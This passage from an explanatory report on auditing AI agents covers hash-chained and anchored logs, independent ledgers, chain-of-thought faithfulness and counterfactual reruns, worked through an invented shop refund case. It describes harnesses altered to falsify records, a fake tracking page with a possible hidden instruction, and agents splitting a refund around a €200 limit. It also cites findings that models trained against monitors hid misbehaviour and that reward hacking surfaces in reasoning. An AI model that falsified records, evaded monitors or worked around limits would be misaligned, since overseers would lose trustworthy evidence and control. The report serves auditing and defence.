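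A more immediate limitation is that the framework covers only structural policies. The paper gives an example of a rule the framework doesn't cover, which is that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer. The shop has similar rules if it expects its agent to treat customers fairly or to pay only when a parcel is really missing. A person could judge compliance with these rules by reading the messages and the sources, so their content is worth keeping even where no automatic check uses it.

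The decidability rate ignores such rules, so an operator can raise its score by leaving difficult rules off the list. By convention, an operator with no structural rules scores 100%. The figure means little unless the operator also publishes the rules it counted and the ones it left out.

Nian and colleagues also treat interpretability as largely a matter of how faithful the record is. That seems right if interpretability means understanding what an entry describes, but not if it means knowing what caused the action.

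## Making the record checkable by an outsider

Even if the shop's record has every field on the minimum list, an outsider, such as the customer or a regulator, still has to take the shop's word that nobody has changed the record since the run and that it was accurate when the harness wrote it. Cryptography is good at detecting later changes, but it cannot show that an entry was accurate to begin with. To check that, an auditor needs a second account of the run from a source the harness does not control.

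### From an editable log to an anchored one

Nian and colleagues grade the protection on a record from level 0 to level 3. Anchoring goes one step further.

1. An editable log (level 0) has no protection. Anyone with access to the file can change €160 to €16 without leaving a trace.
2. An append-only log (level 1) accepts new entries but does not let users delete or reorder old ones. An administrator can often switch this restriction off.
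3. A hash chain (level 2) stores in each entry the hash of the entry before it, so a change to one entry breaks its link with the next.
4. Signed entries (level 3) also carry a digital signature.
5. An anchored log is one whose latest hash the operator regularly deposits with somebody else, such as a timestamping service.

The shop's three payments show how a chain works. The program computes each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. The hashes below are made up and shortened to four characters, while real ones from SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64.

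| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First refund, €160 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Second refund, €160 | 7c1e | b03a |
| 3 | Third refund, €160 | b03a | 52f9 |

Now someone changes the second refund to €16. An auditor who recomputes the hash of entry 2 gets e418, which does not match the stored b03a. The editor could replace the stored hash with e418, but entry 3 still lists b03a as its previous hash. If the editor corrects that too, the hash of entry 3 changes from 52f9 to 9d60, and every link matches again. The only remaining sign of the edit is that the chain ends in 9d60 instead of 52f9, which an auditor can notice only with a copy of 52f9 that the editor could not alter.

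Signatures stop a stranger, who doesn't have the private key, from rewriting the chain in this way, but the shop can sign the new entries just as it signed the old ones. Nian and colleagues also point out that a signature added to a record later gives no assurance about changes made before the signing.

Anchoring closes this gap. If the shop had deposited 52f9 with a timestamping service on the day of the refunds, the auditor could compare it with 9d60. The authorisation system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) makes its latest hash available for anchoring, since someone with enough access could otherwise rewrite the whole log undetected. Its chain also helps with the conflict between auditing and erasure, because the hashes cover digests of the content rather than the content itself. The operator can therefore erase a customer's data without invalidating the chain.

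Hash-chaining a log adds negligible time compared with a call to a model. *Governed MCP* (2026) measured 0.73 microseconds per decision for its hash-chained log, and a Python prototype takes about 48 microseconds per event.

### Whether the anchor should be a blockchain

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a Python prototype that anchors its log on a public blockchain. The program collects events in batches, typically of 100. It builds a structure called a Merkle tree by hashing each event, then repeatedly combining the hashes in pairs until one remains. It combines that hash with the one for the previous batch and stores only the result on the blockchain, without any event content. To prove that an event belonged to a batch of 100, the operator needs to disclose only the event's entry and about seven hashes.

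The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed those at the last entry because no later entry refers to it. Adding the Merkle batches exposed all of them. Neither layer exposed a fork, in which an operator shows different people two different, internally consistent versions of the log. The anchored hashes exposed all ten forks.

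Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. These are projections from measured usage and assumed fees. Smaller batches cost more but leave less time for tampering before the next deposit. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves 100 seconds.

This is good evidence that blockchain anchoring works and can be cheap, but weak evidence that an operator needs a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test any other kind of anchor, and a timestamping service would also hold a hash that a forked log could not match. They accept that such a service, or a public transparency log, may be simpler and cheaper when the parties already agree on whom to trust. A blockchain has an advantage when two organisations are in dispute and had not agreed on a neutral third party. The shop and its payment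 company could name a timestamping service in their contract.

An anchor also does not preserve the log. If the shop loses the entries, the deposited hash shows that a log existed, but nobody can recover its contents.

### Why a seal cannot prove that an entry was true

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a "seal", their term for a hash chain or signature that a harness computes over its own record, reveals falsehoods written by the harness. They added a hash chain to aider, an open-source coding agent, and modified the program to falsify its record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In 14 others it added a paragraph, which the model never wrote, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records because the program had correctly hashed the false entries.

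*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this for omissions. Suppose the shop's signed record contains one payment of €160 on an order, and the shop claims that its agent kept to the refund limit. In one possible history, the agent made only that payment and complied. In another, it made three payments and exceeded the limit, but the harness recorded only one. The entries, signatures and anchored hashes are identical in both histories, so any method that relies on them alone must reach the same verdict in both. Since "complied" and "violated" would each be wrong in one of the histories, the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

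The proof assumes that the operator may omit actions but never invents any, and that outside record-keepers are accurate. Under the same assumptions, establishing a violation is much easier than establishing compliance. If an auditor can authenticate two payments of €160 on one order, and a complete approval log kept by someone else contains no approval, the agent broke the limit, even if other records are missing. To confirm that the agent complied, the auditor has to rule out every unrecorded payment.

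### What harnesses record in practice

Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the program that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework itself writes it. The other thirteen have no such log. All sixteen have public source code, so the result does not cover closed commercial products. A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that passed. People re-checked parts of the audit but not this property, so the result rests on the two models.

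Records can also be incomplete even if nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it does not accept. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. Altogether, 37 of 412 calls were missing.

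The harness did not carry out the calls it rejected, so these records may still list everything SWE-agent did. But a shop record with a similar gap would omit the blocked €480 refund. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

Nian and colleagues assessed current practice indirectly by looking for security flaws, reasoning that a system with poor security is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. Their scanner reported 617 findings in six open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

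I would be wrong to read 617 as a count of confirmed flaws, since only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier.

When the team ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic triage classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges. Insecure code is also only indirect evidence about record-keeping, so the audit of sixteen frameworks is the more useful result.

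### Whether a careful reader can tell

To test whether a skilled reader would notice when a record is wrong, Dai and colleagues had five coding harnesses work on fourteen tasks. Eight tasks reproduced failures from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for at most seven minutes, which gave 140 runs. They repeated all 140 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5, for another 84 runs.

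Three models then read the records of the first 140 runs. They had to name the software fault, quote their evidence, and judge whether anyone had altered the record. For the last question, the researchers copied 115 records and made one careful change to each copy. Human volunteers did some of the same work.

| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence that was corroborated | Evidence the reader called corroborated | Altered records noticed | Clean records wrongly suspected |
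|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | about 87% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 41% | about 96% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | about 94% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

The records were clearly useful, since no model named the fault in more than 17% of runs when given only the final code. But the models overrated their evidence. A quotation counted as "corroborated" if it came from anything other than the agent's own words, including tool output that the harness had filed. Under a stricter test, which required material written outside the harness, 16% to 22% of the quotations qualified.

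Gemini noticed the most alterations, but it also suspected two in five of the clean records. Omissions were particularly hard to detect. When asked directly whether records were faithful, Sonnet rejected 7 of the 14 aider records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14, but also 11 of 14 honest ones. Sonnet did much better on the invented paragraph about the tests, rejecting all 14 records that contained it. DeepSeek rejected 11 of those 14, the same number as for honest records.

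Newer models will probably catch more alterations, but Zhao's argument implies that no reader can detect an omission if an honest run could have produced the same record.

### A ledger outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, whatever it records, so Dai and colleagues logged both activities in a ledger. A proxy, a program that relays messages, logged everything that passed between the harness and the model. Another process logged every program the harness started and every file it changed. The ledger was append-only and hash-chained, and a public service timestamped its latest hash.

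A program then compares the two accounts in both directions. An item found only in the ledger suggests an omission from the record, while an item found only in the record suggests a fabrication or a rewrite. This comparison found all 28 falsehoods that aider's hash chain had missed and also revealed SWE-agent's missing calls.

An auditor usually has one record and no clean copy to compare it with, so the more important tests used one unfamiliar record at a time. On records from the DeepSeek runs, the checks reported 109 of 115 alterations. The false alarm rate in this test is less certain because it depends on a list of exceptions for text that harnesses legitimately write but that never reaches the model. The program flagged 37 of 115 clean records when it used only the exceptions named in advance, and one when it also used exceptions the researchers added after seeing the records.

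For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers finalized every rule and exception before the first run. The checks reported 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or rewritten text flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of the clean records because they were missing SWE-agent calls. Under the same rules, the checks reported 52 of 56 alterations on the remaining two harnesses and again flagged no clean records for invented text.

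The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add a false passage to each of 100 records. The checks caught all 65 passages that contained new text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the run. After a one-line repair, a stricter version caught all 50 attempts in the second round but also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, although the researchers' version stored 2.78 times as much. The proxy added roughly a millisecond per call. Giving the ledger to the model readers barely changed how often they named the fault, and the study did not test whether it helped them find alterations. The evidence supports comparing the records with the ledger mechanically rather than giving readers the ledger to read.

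### What the ledger misses, and who controls it

A harness could send the model the same false information that it writes in the record, and the log of model traffic would then contain it too. Dai and colleagues built such a harness, which reported failed tests as passed. The other half of the ledger exposed the false reports in all 11 runs where they occurred, because it contained the exit code, a number that a program returns to indicate success or failure. However, an exit code would not expose a changed amount or name. This makes the last tool output of a run a weak point, because the harness never sends it back to the model and the ledger holds only its exit code.

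All the tests used short coding tasks. An agent that pays refunds has most of its effects on other companies' systems, so a log of local programs and files would be less useful.

The most important limit arises when the shop runs both the harness and the ledger. Comparing them then protects the shop against a faulty or hijacked harness, but it doesn't protect the customer against the shop, which could rewrite both accounts so that they agree. Anchoring the ledger would expose a later rewrite but not an account that was false from the start. Two separate companies could also collude to produce matching false accounts.

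Dai and colleagues checked the ledger against the model provider's own copies of the model calls. They retrieved copies of all 708 calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, which receive replies piece by piece, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of calls. Where no outside copy exists, the researchers claim only that the ledger is a consistency check under the operator's control.

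### Who could keep the second account

| Keeper | Independence from the operator | Cost | Privacy | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A separate company, but with an interest in how its model appears | Low if it already stores calls | Already receives the prompts and replies | Actions that never appear in model traffic |
| Tool gateway | Low if the operator runs it | About 8 milliseconds per call in one test | Handles full arguments, including customer data | Calls that bypass it |
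| Cloud host | A separate company, but the operator is its customer | Unmeasured | Could expose files and programs unrelated to the dispute | Effects on outside services |
| Counterparty | High, unless it colludes | Under a millisecond and half a kilobyte per receipt | Already knows its side of the transaction | Anything it took no part in |

A tool gateway is a checkpoint that tool calls pass through before they run. In *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), a policy service allows a call, denies it or sends it to a person, and logs the call's input, the result of every rule and the version of the policy. A gateway is therefore the best place to record refusals.

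Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8 milliseconds for Aegis, and 95% of calls took no more than 14.7 milliseconds. The delay includes a network round trip, a scan of the arguments and the policy check. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The attacks were few and hand-picked, so the test is better evidence of Aegis's speed than of its security. Aegis also signs and chains its records, but that does not make them independent of an operator who holds the keys.

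Approvals need particular care because the agent's own interface often records them. Zhao gives an invented example in which a user confirms an email in the agent's chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no record of granting one. The confirmation shows that someone using the account clicked a button, but not that the email had the authorisation the firm's policy required.

Dai and colleagues logged programs and files in a sandbox they ran themselves. We can infer from their design that a cloud host could in principle log the same things. The host would also have to separate the evidence about one run from everything else on the customer's machines.

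*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request, such as a payment company, sign a receipt for each call, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. An operator could not forge a receipt without the service's key. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds in tests, not counting the time to submit it to the log. Receipts contain hashes of the request and response, so the owner still needs the originals to read details such as a payment amount.

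Publishing receipts reveals which services an agent used, even though the receipts' contents are encrypted. The log's operator could also leave some receipts out of search results, and the owner might not notice. A larger obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

The shop does not have to wait for such a scheme, because payment companies already keep records of payments. Those records would show the three refunds but not the blocked €480 attempt, which never reached the payment company. The model provider's copies should contain that attempt, since the model requested the refund and the harness would normally have sent the refusal back to it. Together, the two sets of records would cover most of what matters in this run, but neither would show an approval that a manager gave in the shop's own system. For that, the shop would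 need a separate approval log that the agent cannot write to.

A second record can reveal a discrepancy without showing what caused it. In another of Zhao's examples, a signed log lists three emails and the mail gateway lists four. The agent might have sent the fourth, or a person using the same account might have.

### When the logs are missing

Sometimes only the agents' final text survives, for instance because someone pasted it into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a method for working out which agent wrote which part. The method uses a secret key to slightly shift each agent's choice of words as it generates text. An auditor with a register of the keys can later look for the resulting patterns.

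Nian and colleagues report that, with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens, the small units of text that models produce, to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, its accuracy at the level of whole agents was only 22% to 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. This result is hard to interpret because a random guess among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. However, the other methods scored far below that range, which suggests that the measure is stricter than a simple guess among agents.

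The operator has to set up the keys before the run, so the method cannot help with an agent that never used them. It also only identifies which agent wrote a text, so it might show that the service agent wrote the email to the customer, but not how many refunds the payment agent made.

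## Explaining why an agent acted

A reliable record of the refund run would show that the service agent opened the imitation tracking page and that €480 left the account afterwards, but not what caused the refund. The agent may have paid because of the page, or it might have paid on the customer's word alone.

### Who is asking

A customer wants to know what decided her case and what would have changed the outcome, and EU law sometimes entitles her to an answer. An engineer wants to find the step that went wrong so that the next run goes better. A regulator usually cares more about whether the same fault affects thousands of customers than about any single case. A court has to decide what caused a loss and who must pay for it, and the opposing party will have a strong incentive to challenge the explanation.

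Most existing tools serve engineers. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier work on agents' records concentrated on debugging and detecting failures, and did much less for regulators, deployers and end users. Lawyers have also begun to take an interest. In *Suspicious Minds*, written for the legal site Lawfare after a summer of incidents involving rogue agents, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

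All four can use the same finding about the cause if it is correct, but they need different amounts of detail. The customer may need two sentences, while the court may need a file of test results.

### Why SHAP and LIME do not locate a fault in a run

SHAP and LIME are widely used methods for explaining single predictions. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, for instance by deleting words, and fits a simple model to the original model's predictions for those copies. SHAP divides a prediction among the input's features according to how much each one adds in combination with the others. Both produce a list of features with a score for each.

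*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) begins by testing these methods on the kind of task they suit, sorting job advertisements into IT jobs and others. The researchers altered the advertisements slightly and checked whether the most influential words kept their order, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The simpler of two classifiers scored 0.86, and the other, a small neural network, scored 0.61. The explanations can therefore be fairly stable, at least for a simple model, though a stable explanation may still be wrong.

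It is hard to decide which output of a run to explain. Suppose the shop applied SHAP to the payment agent's request for the second refund. SHAP might give the highest scores to the amount and the order number in the service agent's handover. Those scores would be accurate but not much help, because the manager wants to know why the handover contained those instructions, and the reason lies several actions earlier. Scoring every action separately would not be enough either. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that the analyst would also need to know which other actions were available at each point, what information the agent had, and how to combine the scores into an account of the whole run.

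They then tested SHAP on a summary of 50 agent runs. They reduced each run to six yes-or-no features, one for each type of fault, trained a simple model to predict success from those features, and applied SHAP to that model. Departing from the user's intent, losing track of the task's state and making incorrect tool calls had the highest scores. The scores are a reasonable summary of which faults accompanied failure across the 50 runs, but they don't show which step of a particular run an engineer should fix. The researchers did not apply SHAP to the text the agents worked from, so their case that it fails there rests more on argument than on experiment.

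### Reading the whole record for faults

The six features came from a different method, in which a model reads the entire record of a run. In the 50 runs, an agent using OpenAI's o4-mini attempted airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Another agent, using GPT-4.1, attempted 33 web research tasks from AssistantBench. GPT-5 then read each record without being told whether the run had succeeded, and noted which of the six types of fault it contained.

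In the airline tasks, losing track of the state of the task, for example by working from outdated details, had the strongest link to failure. Chaduvula and colleagues found this fault in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 38% of runs with the fault and 74% of runs without it.

The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the paper's results table lists 22 failures and 28 successes. With so few runs, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 6. State tracking also stood out most among six faults, so part of its lead may be luck. It did not stand out in the web tasks, but only two of those runs succeeded, too few for a useful comparison.

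A fault in a failed run may not explain the failure. Incorrect tool calls were more common in successful airline runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), perhaps because agents that attempted more complicated calls made more recoverable mistakes.

Chaduvula and colleagues propose that anyone who explains a run should supply a "Minimal Explanation Packet" containing the explanation, the evidence behind it, and some indication of whether it is reliable. The evidence could include the user's request, the tool calls with their results, and the documents the agent read. The indication of reliability could be the outcome of a rerun. For the refund case, the packet could contain a statement that the tracking page led to the refund, a copy of the page with the relevant entries from the record, and the results of tests of that statement. A court or regulator should care most about the tests, since an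 explanation can be plausible and include an accurate list of events but still be wrong about the cause.

Vineis and colleagues' method produces explanations that a customer could read. It divides the user's goal into requirements and goes through the run step by step. For each requirement, it notes whether the agent acted as though the requirement was met and whether the record supports this. Every positive entry must point to a specific place in the record. The method flags any mismatch between the agent's behaviour and the evidence, then writes a short summary. Human and automated evaluators rated these summaries as more faithful and more complete than those of a model simply asked to explain the record.

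"Faithful" here means faithful to the record, which is a weaker standard than identifying the cause. In the refund run, one requirement would be to confirm that the parcel was missing. The agent acted as though it had confirmed this, and the tracking page, a tool result, supported it. The method would therefore probably report no mismatch. Vineis and colleagues state that they do not try to establish whether an agent's tools gave it correct information.

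### The agent's own stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and it is tempting to use it as a ready-made explanation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, consider such text faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision. It does not have to describe every calculation inside the model. They set out four conditions:

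- Causal relevance: each step in the text matters to the conclusion.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion depends on the reasoning in the text, and not on some other factor that the text omits.
- Completeness: the text includes every important factor.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets ordinary standards, such as those of logic.

The last condition, soundness, is debatable. Barez and colleagues call all four conditions necessary, but they also say soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly. An accurate account of bad reasoning would be unsound but still useful to an auditor.

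Researchers often test whether an explanation is complete by planting a hint. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that option even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and justified the wrong answers in detail.

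Models trained to reason at length are better at acknowledging what influenced their answers, but their results vary widely. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint that had influenced its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the share in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 40% to 90% across models. Some of the variation between studies comes from how researchers count acknowledgments. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem.

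Agents get much of their information from tools, so Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested whether this affects what models mention in their reasoning. They asked 15 open-weight models about matters such as a local vote on resettling refugees, and supplied the same information about the user's preferences either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. When an answer followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to state the decision to follow it if the information had come from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in only seven of them.

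The imitation tracking page also reached the service agent through a tool, so the agent could easily fail to mention the page's influence. But this case differs from the tests, each of which contained a single tool call that the researchers wrote in advance. A model may also be more likely to mention a parcel's status than to disclose that it is adjusting its political answers to suit the user.

An auditor can also compare an agent's reasoning with what it did. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) made this comparison for agents playing poker. When the agents had to state their decision on a labelled line, Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted it with its move only 0.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4%. A cruder program, which searched Haiku's reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", reported mismatches 26% of the time. Most were false alarms, because the program often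 picked up moves that Haiku had considered and rejected.

The connection between the reasoning and the decision was weaker. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42% and stated a rule under which it should have raised, but then called because the hand seemed marginal. Such errors made up a third of Haiku's interpretable errors but only 8% of DeepSeek's, and nearly all of Haiku's were too cautious. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, their rate fell by about half.

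For the refund run, an auditor could check whether the payments match the payment agent's stated decision, and whether that decision follows from the limit as the agent described it. A mismatch would be worth investigating. Passing both checks would not show that the stated reasons caused the payments, because an agent can act consistently with reasons that did not influence it.

### Whether the reasoning is still worth reading

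Barez and colleagues mainly worry that people trust chain-of-thought text too much. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 involving chain-of-thought reasoning relied on the text accurately describing the model's internal workings. In medicine, 14 of 35 papers did. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, so the overall percentage is approximate. Barez and colleagues recommend against treating such text as a sufficient explanation without further checks.

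Most researchers who defend the use of an agent's reasoning text accept that it is incomplete, but they argue that someone monitoring the agent needs only some sign that it is doing something wrong, not a full account of its reasoning. Baker and colleagues found in 2025, for instance, that reasoning text could reveal when agents were exploiting flaws in how their training rewarded them. Some also argue that models need to write out intermediate steps to solve hard problems, so those steps must be part of what produces the answer.

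Barez and colleagues accept much of this, and they want people to keep using the text for monitoring. But they note that a model may rely on its written steps in one task and write steps that don't affect its answer in another. They also cite a less encouraging result from the same study by Baker and colleagues. Models trained with rewards for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor learned to write such reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

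The text is therefore useful mainly as a source of leads. If the payment agent wrote that it would split the refund to stay under the limit, the shop would have a strong reason to test that explanation. The shop could conclude very little if the agent didn't mention the limit.

The argument that models need to write out their steps is also getting weaker as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on the institute's tests, that many of the properties that make AI possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. Auditors therefore have less and less reason to assume that a model will write out its steps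 when it makes a difficult decision.

### Changing one thing and running it again

Counterfactual testing is a more direct way to find out whether something influenced a model. The tester changes that thing and sees whether the model's behaviour changes. Because a model's output varies between attempts, the tester has to run each version many times and compare how often the behaviour occurs.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the process in four steps:

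1. A program collects 30 responses to each prompt from the model under study.
2. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question for detecting that behaviour.
3. The investigating model edits the prompt and collects another 30 responses. A separate model answers the same yes-or-no question for each response. In the more thorough version, the investigating model tries about 10 to 15 edits, some of which test rival explanations.
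4. A judging model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the researchers discard those with low scores.

In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B incorrectly described the output range of a short function called randomNum, which has two parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first parameter, rounds the result down and adds the second, so the values 10 and 2 produce a number from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error occurred in only 1 of 30.

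Other edits helped rule out other causes. The error rate was still 93% when the function appeared without the surrounding program, so that code was not responsible. It was 43% when the prompt asked Gemma to look for bugs, which suggests that reluctance to criticise the user's code was not the main cause. Renaming only "max" reduced the error rate to 17%, and renaming only "min" reduced it to 7%, so most of the effect came from the two names appearing together.

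Counterfactual tests can also show that a model's stated reason is false. In another investigation, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But the main cause was the show's position at the top of the list. When the investigating model moved the show to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

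A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model, excluding the cost of running the model under study. Karvonen and colleagues found that a cheaper investigating model could do the work for less than a tenth of the price. Testing an agent would cost more, because each rerun may require many model calls and a realistic simulation of the agent's tools, whereas most of their prompts came from ordinary chat conversations and the responses were short. They also built their main evaluation from behaviours with fairly clear causes, so disputes may not always produce a result as clear as the renamed parameters.

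### Whether tools that look inside the model help

Interpretability tools examine the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text, called activations. In principle, they could identify a cause that the model's reasoning leaves out, without any reruns. Karvonen and colleagues tested three such tools:

- An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations.
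- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features, each with a short label.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They already knew the answers from their experiments. In some trials Opus had only the transcript, and in others it could also consult one of the tools up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models under study. They didn't improve predictions by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

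The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output contained an explicit causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Opus therefore had to guess which of the many things in the output was the cause, much as it did with the transcript alone.

This is fairly strong evidence against using these three tools by themselves to explain an agent's action, but not against every interpretability method. The same kinds of tool have helped researchers find hidden behaviours that others had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that alter activations and observe the effect, because those come close to running the counterfactual test.

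A model does not seem to have special insight into its own behaviour. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would affect themselves and each other. Each model's predictions about itself were no better than the other model's predictions about it. Asking an agent why it acted may produce a useful hypothesis, but these results give no reason to trust its answer more than a well-informed outsider's.

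### Rerunning the refund case

The shop can use counterfactual testing to find out whether the fake tracking page led to the refund. The case and the results that follow are invented.

The shop restores the service agent's prompt to its state after the agent read the order. It uses the same models, instructions and stored memory as the original run, but replaces the payment system with a simulation so that no money moves. In 30 reruns, the request for tracking information returns the saved copy of the imitation page. In another 30, it returns a message that tracking is unavailable. The shop decides beforehand to count a rerun as a refund if the simulated system pays the customer any amount.

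The agents pay a refund in 27 of the 30 reruns with the page and in 2 of the 30 without it. These are rates of 90% and 6.7%, a difference of 83 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 30 + 0.067 × 0.933 / 30) ≈ 0.14,

or about 14 points either way. This formula is rough when rates are close to 0% or 100%. A method better suited to such rates gives a range of about 62 to 91 points, which is still a very large effect. With 30 reruns of each version, the shop could not detect a small one. If the agents had paid in 10 reruns with the page and 7 without it, the difference would have been 10 points, give or take 23.

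Only the tracking result differed between the two sets, so the shop can conclude that it caused the different outcomes in the reruns, and probably had the same effect in the original run. On these figures, about 2 of the 27 refunds would have happened without the page, so it was decisive in at least 25, or 93%. This estimate applies to the original run only if the reruns closely reproduced its conditions.

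The reruns do not show which part of the page mattered: the false parcel status, the carrier's logo or a hidden instruction to the agent could each have been responsible. The message that tracking was unavailable may also have discouraged refunds, in which case the comparison exaggerates the page's effect. The page may have worked only together with the customer's report. The shop would need more reruns to separate these possibilities.

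The reruns also don't show why the agents split the refund, because the shop counted one payment and three payments as the same result. To find out, the shop would keep the imitation page, change something else and count how often the agents split the refund.

| Change in the reruns | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Replace the imitation page with a genuine page showing a delivered parcel | Whether the false status mattered, or any tracking page would have led to a refund |
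| Keep the imitation page but remove the customer's claim that the parcel is missing | Whether the page was enough by itself |
| Raise the refund limit to €500 | Whether the limit led the agents to split the payment |
| State in the handover that the €200 limit covers all payments on an order | Whether the payment agent had misunderstood the limit |

If the agents made a single €480 payment whenever the limit allowed it, the limit was a cause of the split. That would not settle whether they split the payment to avoid the block, because a misunderstanding of the limit could produce the same three payments. The payment agent may have interpreted the limit as applying to each payment separately, and treated three payments of €160 as a permitted way to refund the full amount. Or it may have had the correct rule in its prompt and worked around it.

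The clearer handover would help the shop tell whether the agents had misunderstood the limit or exploited its vagueness. If they continued to split refunds after reading that the limit covered the whole order, a misunderstanding would no longer be a convincing explanation. If they stopped, a misunderstanding would be more likely, but the shop could not be certain, because a clearer rule might also stop an agent that had been exploiting a vague one.

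## Tying an agent's credentials to a responsible person

Reruns could show the shop why its agents split the refund, but not who authorized them to pay refunds. To find that out, an investigator has to trace the agents' credentials back to a person who had the authority to grant them. Credentials are the certificates, tokens and keys that a program presents to prove its identity or permissions.

### Four levels of identity

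"The payment agent" could refer to several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four levels of agent identity, and each needs its own evidence.

| Level | In the refund case | Possible evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that the payment agent calls | A hash of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Until someone retrains the model |
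| Configured agent | The payment agent's instructions, tools and settings | A hash of the instructions | One session or task |
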